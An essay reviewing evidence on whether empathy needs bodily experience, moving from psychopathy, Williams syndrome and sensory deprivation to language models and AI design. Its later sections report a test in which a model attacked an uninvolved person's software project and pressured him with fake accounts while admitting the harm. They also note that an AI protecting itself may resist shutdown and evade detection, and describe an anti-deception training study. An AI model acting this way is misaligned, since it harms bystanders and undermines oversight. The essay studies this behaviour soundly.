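In *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy*, Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues (2024) screened 369 students for psychopathic traits and tested 49 people from the top and bottom fifths. A machine pressed on a fingernail, sometimes gently and sometimes hard enough to hurt. The 23 high scorers rated the pressure at 34 out of 100 on average, and the 26 low scorers at 40. Participants also rated photographs of accidents, such as a hand caught in a car door. The high scorers rated these at 35 on average and the low scorers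 at 57, a much wider gap. The high scorers' skin also responded less to the photographs, a sign of weaker arousal. On a questionnaire, they scored 1.6 standard deviations lower than the low scorers on concern for others, but only about 0.6 lower on perspective-taking.

Comparing the highest and lowest scorers on a scale exaggerates the differences among people in general. High scorers may also have played down pain to look tough. Skin measurements taken while the machine pressed on participants' own fingers did not differ between the groups, but they were so inconsistent that they could easily have missed a difference.

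Feeling less pain is unlikely to be the main reason people with psychopathic traits are callous, because people who feel no pain at all have ordinary empathy scores. Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy*, reviewed eight studies with 573 participants from the general population. Stronger psychopathic traits did go with a higher tolerance of pressure and electric shocks, but not of cold.

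The largest pooled results come from questionnaires. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies with a total of 5,328 people from the general population. Eleven of the studies measured psychopathy. Psychopathic traits correlated at −0.35 with emotional empathy and −0.23 with the ability to understand others' feelings. The first correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people in emotional empathy. Some of that correlation may be circular, since a person who admits to being callous on a psychopathy questionnaire will probably say much the same on an empathy questionnaire.

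Performance tests reduce this problem and suggest a sharper contrast between understanding feelings and sharing them. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with stronger psychopathic traits described themselves as much worse at understanding others, with a correlation of −0.55 after adjustment for age and gender. On a performance test, these traits had almost no correlation with understanding others (−0.04) but were associated with lower emotional empathy (−0.35). This fits the idea that people can understand a feeling without being moved by it, and it counts against the idea that reasoning fully explains concern.

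Across 43 comparisons, people high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on emotional empathy than people low in it. A study with only 12 patients would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference that size, however many people it compared them with. The ordinary scores of people without pain on empathy questionnaires therefore do not rule out a reduction as large as the average one in psychopathy.

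#### Is the difference in the brain?

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at photographs of painful accidents to hands and feet. The men imagined the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else. In the 37 men with high psychopathy scores, the insula, cingulate cortex and amygdala responded in the typical way when they imagined their own pain, but the pattern was atypical when they imagined another person's. The researchers had matched the groups for age, intelligence and past drug abuse, among other things, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

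This suggests that the difference lies in how the brain processes other people's pain, but later reviews have cast doubt on such findings. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and the middle of the frontal lobes, a region that includes the area Decety links to concern for others.

The link with empathy may itself be weak in people assessed with the Hare checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which covered 66 studies of 5,711 people. About 11% of the 1,672 results were statistically significant, roughly twice what chance alone would produce. Counting results this way can hide a real effect, because small studies often miss one. However, a real effect should reach significance more often in studies with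 greater power, and the higher-powered studies had a smaller share of significant results, 11% compared with 19% in low-powered studies. Larsen and colleagues suspect that researchers produced some of the positive results by trying several analyses.

Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) pooled eight studies in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*. They found an average correlation of −0.01 between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). The tasks included gambling, controlling impulses and naming emotions. Many of the studies in Larsen's review also tested whether people could recognise emotions. A callous person might do well on all of these tasks, so the reviews are weaker evidence about concern for others than about emotional ability.

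People can feel pain and see faces and still report little concern for others, so having these senses is not enough to produce such concern. It is much less clear that an innate brain fault causes low concern. Psychopathic traits could partly result from a harsh childhood. Clinicians also use callousness to diagnose psychopathy, so people with the diagnosis show low concern partly by definition.

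### Williams syndrome and the attraction of strangers

Williams syndrome has a clearer genetic cause, the loss of about 25 to 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. It occurs in an estimated one in 7,500 to one in 20,000 births. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* describes people with the syndrome as affectionate and overly friendly, with a strong drive to engage even with strangers. They can see, hear and feel, although many are unusually sensitive to certain sounds. *Sensory Processing in Williams Syndrome* gives their average IQ as 55.

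People with Williams syndrome have no additional way of perceiving others, so their friendliness seems to come from how rewarding they find people. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* reports that feedback from other people helps them learn. The genes missing in the syndrome include some that contribute to the development of the amygdala and of the system that uses oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Two of them, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, are also linked to sociability in the general population. Decety and Moriguchi think that mammals almost certainly inherit an impulse to care for their offspring, but they are much less sure that an impulse to care for more distant relatives or unrelated people is inherited. Williams syndrome suggests that genes can at least affect how attractive people find strangers.

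*Williams syndrome* (2022) used eye tracking to compare 37 people with the syndrome and 167 without. Typical children and adults looked at a person's eyes sooner and more often than at the mouth, but people with the syndrome had no such preference. They can therefore be strongly drawn to people even though they don't favour the eyes. This counts slightly against Steven Byrnes's suggestion that eye contact is an especially strong trigger of innate social drives, though a voice or the rest of the face might be enough to trigger them. People with the syndrome also had slower eye movements, which the researchers interpret as a sign of low arousal.

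Being drawn to people does not guarantee social skill or kindness. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* notes that children with the syndrome may approach people indiscriminately, have little awareness of stranger danger and struggle to keep a conversation going. According to *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes*, 30 to 35% of people with the syndrome meet the criteria for autism on a standard observation test, and anxiety tends to make people with the syndrome less sociable as they get older. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* describes the label "hypersocial" as useful but incomplete. Hugging everyone she meets shows that a girl enjoys company, but not whether she would give her lunch to someone who was hungry.

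Williams syndrome is good evidence that genes can change how much people want company while leaving the main senses working. It is weaker evidence that concern for others also has a genetic origin, because the syndrome also brings intellectual disability, anxiety and poor social judgement, which could affect how people treat others.

### What no case removes

Everyone with the conditions in the table grew up with a body that needed food and warmth. Even Kim's brain could probably detect a chill or a recent meal without any signal from her skin. Most of the others, including people without pain, had nearly all of their interoception, so they could learn in several ways what feeling bad is like.

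They also all had a hypothalamus and a brainstem, which in Byrnes's model contain the innate social drives. Möbius syndrome affects nerves that leave the brainstem, but most of the brainstem still works. The conditions in the table therefore show what happens when these regions receive less information or have fewer ways to act on it, but not whether a person would develop concern without the drives.

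Finally, every child in these studies had human caregivers. The infants whom René Spitz observed in institutions could see, hear and feel but had no devoted adult, and they did far worse than Kim. The comparison is rough, because those infants also missed out on touch, play and conversation. But it suggests that lacking a responsive adult may harm a child more than lacking any one sense.

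## What people and language models learn about sensations they have never had

Responsive adults also talk to children about sensations the children will never have. A girl born blind hears that the sky is blue, and a boy who feels no pain hears that the stove will hurt him. British philosophers such as Locke and Hume thought that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. In the 1930s, an educational psychologist called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms", on the theory that the words meant nothing to them. The same doubt applies more strongly to language models, because they learn mostly from text.

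### Words for looking and shining

In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old called Kelli. When they asked her to look, she held out her hands. But when they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She evidently knew that her mother could find out about things without touching them.

*There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) examined how detailed this knowledge is in adults. The researchers asked 25 people who had been blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The pairs included "to peek" and "to stare", and "to glow" and "to blaze". The survey took six to eight hours, spread over several weeks. The researchers included vegetable names written as verbs, such as "to carrot", to check that participants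 were paying attention.

Sighted people also disagree somewhat about these words, so the researchers collected ratings from 266 people online as well. For verbs of seeing, the online group's average ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the sighted participants and 0.81 with those of the blind participants. For verbs of light, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups ranked the pairs in the same order.) Blind and sighted people both distinguished brief glances from long stares, and steady lights from flashing ones.

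One objection is that the blind participants may have known only which words turn up in similar sentences. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, because blind people also define visual words sensibly and use the same brain regions as sighted people to reason about what somebody saw. The objection may also distinguish too sharply between knowing how a word is used and knowing what it means. Learning how people use "peek" in sentences could be a large part of learning its meaning, for sighted people as well.

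### Yellow bananas

Blind people's knowledge of colour is patchier. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim (not the Kim who was born without touch) and her colleagues asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people for the usual colours of 54 objects. Only half the blind participants said bananas were yellow, while almost all the sighted ones did. One likely reason is that people seldom mention the colour of an ordinary banana, since nearly everyone they talk to has seen one.

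The blind participants did much better at predicting when colours would vary. Like the sighted participants, they expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. The two groups also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Nobody could have memorised the answers for invented objects, so the blind participants must have used a more general understanding of why things have the colours they do.

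Other studies have found similar gaps in blind people's knowledge of particular facts. Some blind adults judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, placing orange between red and yellow, while others give quite different answers. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions a study in which both groups agreed that elephants were larger than cows, but only sighted people thought the same of bears. Language seems to be a better source for things people explain to one another than for things they can all see.

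### Kim and the rough day

Some theorists thought touch would be different. They believed we understand the phrase "a rough day" partly by reactivating memories of rough surfaces, such as sandpaper. In a brain-imaging study of seven people, phrases like this produced more activity in areas involved in touch than plain equivalents such as "a bad day" did. Kim has never felt a surface, so she has no such memories to reactivate.

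In *The unembodied metaphor*, Phillips, Grenoble and Mason (2023) gave Kim 80 short scenes and asked her to complete each with one of four idioms. In one scene, Liza gets $5,000 off the price of her first car, and the right answer is "drove a hard bargain". The choices also included "made a rough guess", so Kim could not succeed just by picking phrases about touch.

The researchers gave the same test to 24 of her friends and relatives, who probably use many of the same idioms, and to 39 people online. Thirteen of the online group scored close to chance, apparently because they were not paying attention, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The table shows the average scores for the two comparison groups.

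| Type of idiom | Kim | Friends and family (24) | Online group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch (out of 30) | 29 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Visual or non-sensory (out of 30) | 30 | 28.6 | 28.4 |
| Taste (out of 10) | 9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Body parts (out of 10) | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

These scores are strong evidence that people can understand touch idioms without ever having felt anything. They are weaker evidence that Kim understands touch itself. A person can learn that "hard as nails" describes somebody tough without knowing much about what hardness feels like, and the test was too easy to reveal a subtle difference. The researchers wonder whether "a rough day" is a metaphor for Kim or whether "rough" has a second meaning for her. Lenore Grenoble, one of the three, suspects that most people learn such phrases by association anyway, according to the University of Chicago's *Learning about sensation without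 experiencing it*.

The researchers also recorded nearly six hours of Kim's conversation, in which she used words like "hard" and "rough" naturally. But she said, "My definitions come strictly from what other people have told me." When a care attendant once described shreds of wet paper towel on her trousers as "gritty", Kim was puzzled and asked whether she meant like rocks. She also assumed from the name that grits, the maize porridge, were gritty, until her mother told her they weren't.

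That account is incomplete, because she also judges texture by sight and hardness by the sound an object makes when she knocks it against something. She made her mistake about grits for the same reason the blind participants made theirs about bananas. They lacked a fact that other people learn from experience and rarely need to mention.

### Giving language models the same questions

A language model trained only on text cannot knock on a table or look at it. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people. The model and the participants judged how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers.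 In each pair, many colours would be useful on one object and pointless or distracting on the other.

The blind participants, the sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. The table shows how closely their answers agreed.

| Comparison | Correlation across all objects | Correlation of differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
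| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (could be due to chance) |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They think blind people work out an object's colours from what its maker wanted, whereas GPT-4 may rely more on its enormous memory for text. Still, GPT-4's answers about differences within pairs matched blind people's answers more closely than sighted people's. We would expect this if both GPT-4 and blind people depend on what others have said about objects, while sighted people also remember the objects themselves.

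When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answer for the instruction manual, it referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. The model had learned to write as people do, so a model's descriptions of its own experience are poor evidence that it has any.

#### Smell, taste and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. The models rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales, and the researchers compared these ratings with those from two large surveys of people. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Five concerned movement of different parts of the body,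 and six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it.

At first, the models replied to questions about senses and movement that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, four of 24 on the senses and two of 20 on movement. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4. The models may have done poorly on movement partly because people seldom describe which muscles they use to pick a flower.

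GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to sight, which suggests that learning from images helped. Gemini's improvements over PaLM showed the same pattern, but more weakly. These models also differed in size and in other ways that the companies have not fully disclosed, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

Training on images does not guarantee human-like answers about sight. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o mini, which can process images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, no better than guessing.

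Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of other words. The similarity between the model's overall pattern of sensory and movement ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no new sense. Training it on Dutch ratings raised its score on English words to 0.58. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from differences in how the model and people used the rating scales. However, training the model on similar information in a question-and-answer format helped very little, so the skill it learned from the ratings may be fairly narrow.

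#### Newer models and abstract words

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2023, though they found that the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All three can process images, and Gemini can also process sound, but the study tested them only with text.

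Language models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, and larger models generally did better. The researchers estimate that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89.

The results were very different on a more open-ended task, in which the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and other inner states, but the models did so much less and gave related words more often. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.37 with people's, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better.

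The human answers in this experiment came from a study of German words, which could have made the models' English answers look less human. But a second experiment, with different words and a different way of classifying the answers, gave nearly the same result. The models therefore seem to have learned which words people connect with feelings, but their answers seldom mention feelings unprompted. This could be because the models have no feelings that would lead to such answers. It could also be because companies train models to give informative answers, and a list of related ideas looks more informative than a memory of being treated unfairly.

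### Emotion concepts inside models

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for emotion concepts in the internal activity of two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used a tool that separates this activity into simpler components called features. Some features were more active for words that people rate as emotional or social. When the researchers increased the activity of a feature related to inner states, the model generated more references to feelings and other inner states.

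Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shorter account of this work, published under the same title by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, suggests that these representations might develop because training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits. The model may then come to imitate parts of human psychology, including emotions.

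A representation of fear would be useful to a language model even if the model never felt afraid, because frightened people speak and act differently from calm ones. Koster-Hale and colleagues found that the brains of people born blind distinguish between a character who sees something and one who hears it, although these people have never seen anything themselves. Similarly, finding fear represented inside a model is only weak evidence that the model feels it. But the representation could still affect what the model does, so it matters for safety even if the model feels nothing.

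### Learning from people who have bodies

Blind people and Kim can connect what they hear with feelings of their own. When somebody tells a blind girl that a sunset is beautiful, she can think of music she loves. Kim has had plenty of bad days, so she only needed to learn that people call them "rough". A model trained on text has to learn about both roughness and bad days from people's words.

People also learn from far less language than models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 learned from. A child can ask about a confusing word, as Kim did about "gritty", whereas a model's initial training on text uses only what others have already written.

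In each case, somebody else had the sensation first. Kim could learn the word "gritty" because other people had felt grit and named it. If nobody had ever had a sense of touch, the word would probably not exist for her or a language model to learn. The models' successes therefore show that a learner can acquire a good deal of this knowledge without a body, but not that the knowledge could have arisen if nobody had ever had one.

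None of these studies tested whether people can also learn concern for others through language. Kim's friendships do not answer this question, because she could see and hear her parents before she understood any language. Nor do the results from the blind participants, who had felt pain and comfort from birth. A separate question is whether knowing that burns hurt gives a language model any motive to prevent them.

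## Whether an AI needs a vulnerable body to care about people

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio doubts that knowing about burns would give an AI a motive to prevent them, because the AI has nothing of its own to lose. Steven Byrnes thinks an AI would need something like our innate social drives, but not a human body. A third view is that an AI can learn to treat people well from human writing and feedback on its answers, which is roughly how developers train language models now.

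### Something to lose

Living things keep their bodies in a state compatible with life through a process called homeostasis. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) think feelings express how well this process is going and help guide behaviour. They propose building robots that have to keep themselves within similar limits, and that might therefore come to care about what they do. *Mind the matter*, which supports the idea, quotes their plan to begin by "introducing vulnerability", using soft and fragile materials instead of armour.

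Man and Damasio were asking how a machine could have goals of its own. Both later joined Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) in extending the argument to other people. That team objects that work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising feelings and performing sympathy. It ignores affect, the feeling itself, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

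1. An agent cares about what happens only if some things are good or bad for it.
2. Things are good or bad for an agent only if it can come to harm, as a living body can.
3. An agent cares about harm to someone else by responding partly as though the harm were its own.
4. An agent that cannot respond in this way may still work out what people feel, but has no reason to mind. Human sociopaths are like this, and they hurt people.
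5. An AI that cannot come to harm will therefore behave like a sociopath, however well it talks about feelings.

Evidence from people born without pain weakens the third step. If we could respond only to kinds of harm we had felt ourselves, Danziger's patients should not have had ordinary empathy scores. Their scores are compatible with a less demanding version of the step, in which we need to have felt some kind of harm, because the patients had felt other kinds and may have drawn on those.

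These cases do not challenge the first two steps of the argument. People who feel no pain are more vulnerable than most of us, because nothing warns them of an injury. Kim also lacks this warning, but she is still in danger and knows it. Cameron, the Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety, is perhaps the closest to someone who does not mind being hurt, but her skin still burns and nobody has tested her empathy.

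The comparison with sociopaths weakens the argument's proposal to make AI vulnerable. People with strong psychopathic traits also have vulnerable bodies and feel pain, so vulnerability is not enough to produce concern. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas an AI fears nothing. That might be a reason to make an AI vulnerable, but someone who behaves well only to avoid punishment is not concerned for others in the sense used here.

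#### Connecting one's own harm to someone else's

Damasio's idea may not require a soft robot. In the version Crable describes, programmers would make certain variables inside an AI stand for its "health" or "integrity", and the AI would try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio has a US patent on the idea.

Somebody still has to decide which actions upset the balance. Imagine an AI that looks after a patient at home. Let its discomfort be the distance between its health variable and the ideal value, and suppose we can measure the patient's discomfort too. Its reward for an action could then be:

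reward = a × (fall in the AI's discomfort) + b × (fall in the patient's discomfort)

Suppose an AI gives weight a to its own condition and weight b to a patient's. If a is large and b is zero, the AI will leave the patient on the floor whenever helping would drain its battery. If a is zero and b is positive, it will help even though nothing can hurt it. In this simple case, the AI's behaviour towards the patient depends on b, and making the AI vulnerable raises only a.

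Damasio could reply that b is only a record unless the patient's suffering registers as the AI's own. Crable quotes him as saying that an AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In that design, the patient's discomfort would directly change the AI's health variable. The AI's vulnerability would then contribute something, but programmers would still have to add that connection.

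In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, Damasio's co-author, tried this with simple simulated agents in small artificial worlds. Each agent had to maintain an internal state, which gave it a form of vulnerability. Some agents could observe a partner's state, and others had their own state disturbed by the partner's distress. Only the agents disturbed in this way helped, so being vulnerable and having information about a partner's needs were not enough to produce helpful behaviour.

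Vulnerability could also make an AI more dangerous. A hungry child has a reason to take the last biscuit, and an AI that protects its own health likewise has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Crable mentions that threatening an AI with shutdown might teach it to avoid detection. And if such a machine really had feelings, its builders would have created something that people could mistreat. Man and Damasio claim only that their machines would have "equivalents to feeling", which leaves open whether the machines would really feel anything.

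### Social drives without a human body

Byrnes would put most of the effort into something like b. His proposal, revised in January 2026, concerns "brain-like" AI, a future system that would learn from experience and reward much as he thinks the brain does. Its programmers could choose what to reward. To show why this choice matters, he imagines setting the reward to zero in MuZero, a program that teaches itself games such as chess and Go. It would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

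His formula for a brain-like AI that cares about people is:

appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = prosocial goals and values

To supply the instincts, researchers would work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and morality, and write a version of them into the AI, which they might also edit. Byrnes thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying an enemy's suffering are separable, so programmers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though he expects side effects. Williams syndrome gives this idea a little support, since genes can evidently change how drawn people are to strangers, but the syndrome also often involves anxiety and a poor sense of danger, which is a reason to take side effects seriously.

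Byrnes objects to a shortcut many people suggest, which is to raise the AI in a loving family. He says people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result, and that a rock would gain nothing from it. Mason and colleagues concluded that love was what mattered in Kim's development, but by Byrnes's reasoning, her parents' love may have worked only because her brain was ready to respond to it.

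Byrnes also expects the effects of an AI's childhood to fade. Children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better, and a brain-like AI would likewise keep learning after it left its early environment. He still thinks that environment deserves attention, partly because an AI might do something irreversible, or change its own program, before the effects faded.

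#### Learning by watching

Raising an AI among people could be very slow. An AI running a thousand times faster than a brain could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to wait for people to answer. Byrnes therefore suggests that it might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps on video, with labels marking which characters deserve admiration.

A library of videos might not be enough to teach an AI about minds, because watching and listening may be a poor way to learn about them. The deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only watched other people, and the children with severe cerebral palsy who mostly listened, had trouble understanding that people can hold false beliefs, although brain injury may partly explain the children's difficulty. But an AI could have a command of language that the Nicaraguan adults never had. And these studies tested the understanding of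 beliefs, but people can care about others without understanding their beliefs.

#### An easy safety argument and a hard one

Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that an AI with social instincts would be safe. The easy way is to look at how people behave and expect the same of the AI, which applies if the AI falls within the human range in every respect. The hard way is to understand exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and use that to predict how an unfamiliar kind of mind will turn out. He says this explanation would fill a whole textbook, which nobody has written.

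He accepts that the easy argument is unavailable, because a future AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Researchers will probably copy the drives imperfectly, and he suggests they can realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most human social behaviour. The AI might also have ten times as many neurons as a human brain, and he sees no clear link between intelligence and kindness in people that we could use to predict the effect.

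People with rare conditions widen the range of human bodies we can learn from, but such an AI is still far outside it. Kim's friendships make it unlikely that social drives need signals from the skin, so an engineer could probably leave out artificial skin. But her case is not evidence that hunger can be left out too. Byrnes thinks programmers could simulate hormones or a whole body if these turned out to be important. They may well be able to, but they would first have to find out which bodily signals the drives depend on, and the human cases provide evidence about only some of those signals.

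Byrnes worries that even a successful design might not last, because competition would favour selfish and ruthless AIs over generous ones. He also presents his plan as one path to investigate alongside more direct ways of controlling what an AI wants.

### Learning to behave well from human text

Language models learn caring behaviour from text instead, and defenders of this route do not need to show that a model has drives or feelings. People with bodies wrote nearly all the text that the first models learned from. They described what suffering is like, and wrote apologies, advice columns, nursing manuals and novels showing how decent people respond to it. A model that learns to continue such text picks up much of this conduct, and developers then use feedback to favour the considerate parts. If the model reliably acts as a caring person would, it may matter little to the people it deals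 with that it has never been hurt.

Byrnes is generally sceptical of attempts to make powerful AI safe, but he thinks language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way, which he attributes to their imitation of human writing. He does not expect the same benefit in a brain-like AI that learns from reward.

People born without pain rated written descriptions of injuries much as other people did, which gives some support to the idea that what we hear from others can make up for experience we lack. But these patients may already have cared about people when they learned about injuries. A model trained on text would have to learn both the facts and the caring from that text.

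One reason for doubt is that the considerate character may be easy to replace. Crable reports that Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, found that a little prompting made chatbots take on psychopathic or narcissistic traits, often in a darker form than she had asked for. Strongly prosocial prompts made them only roughly neutral. Lulla also describes a model that began to make racist remarks and talk about killing people after it was told that the capital of Germany is Paris. The prompted chatbots' behavior could fairly be compared to a kind actor playing a villain, but the other model's behavior is harder to explain as acting because nobody had asked it to play a role.

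#### Knowing about harm and acting on it

A security incident in July 2026 provides more detailed evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also made fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

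In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped the model just before the attack and made up to 16 edits to the summary it used to keep track of its work. The edits suggested or stated that the target was a real, uninvolved person. The researchers then either let the model carry on or asked it about the target.

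The more evidence the summary contained, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. After about four changes, it gave this answer more often than not. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 changes. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking would cause harm. For three of the six, the gap between their answers and their actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

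This is almost the opposite of the problem that people born without pain have when they judge accidents. They seem to lack information, and nothing suggests that they do not care. Mythos 5 had the information and could repeat it on request, but that did not stop the attack. Christov-Moore and colleagues would expect this of a machine that understands harm but is not moved by it.

Lack of a body is not the only possible explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. The model often gave bad arguments that its target was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all the invalid justifications they found favoured the conclusion that would let the model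 continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. People with all their senses do it too, as when a driver who has had three pints and wants to go home decides that he feels fine.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. This direct prohibition had much more effect than evidence that somebody would get hurt, which is not what we would expect if concern for that person had been guiding the model. But a rule is also harder to explain away than a fact, and it is still worrying that the model attacked three times despite a plain instruction.

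#### Differences between models

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
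| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

None of these models has a vulnerable body, so the lack of one cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Differences in training are a more likely cause, and Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. This gives some support to the view that training can be enough.

However, the low figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that an attack would run into practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they held back. GPT-6 Astra is a special case because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

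Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models too heavily for completing tasks, but they did not have the training details and call their evidence indirect. They studied only cybersecurity challenges, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour. Their results still make it risky to judge a model's concern by asking it about harm. Empathy questionnaires have a similar weakness, though the people who fill them in have at least lived with others who could see how they behaved.

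### Training a model to treat others like itself

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio have tried to change how models represent other people. They took the idea from research on shared representations in the brain. In 2024 they published a method called self-other overlap training. It uses pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is about the model and the other about someone else. Training then reduces this quantity:

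gap = average of (activity for the "self" prompt − activity for the "other" prompt)²

Activity here means a set of numbers inside the model. To test the effect, the researchers described two rooms, one with a cheap object and one with an expensive object. They told the model that a man called Bob wanted to steal the expensive one, and asked which room he should go to. They counted sending him to the cheap object as deception.

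| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little of their general ability. The reductions in deception are large, but they may have little to do with concern for others, since most people would lie to a burglar and believe they were right to. The change may also have a simple explanation. A model with the goal of getting the expensive object for itself would name the room that contained it. If training makes the model process Bob's situation as though it were its own, it may name the same room without any regard for Bob.

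Byrnes's argument against empathy by default is a more general objection to this approach. If treating itself and others differently brings an AI more reward, it will learn to do so, however similarly it represents them. A useful AI also has to tell itself apart from others. For example, a robot that sees a thirsty patient should bring water to the patient, not to itself. Further training on tasks like this could therefore undo the overlap, or leave it in place but stop it from affecting what the AI does. In Byrnes's model of the human brain, a special mechanism stops learning from having the equivalent effect. Self-other overlap training changes the AI once and includes nothing to protect that change from later training.

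Brain scans of people born without pain also cast doubt on whether similar activity for oneself and for others is a sign of shared feeling in people. We have even less reason to trust that sign in a language model.

### From one missing channel to all of them

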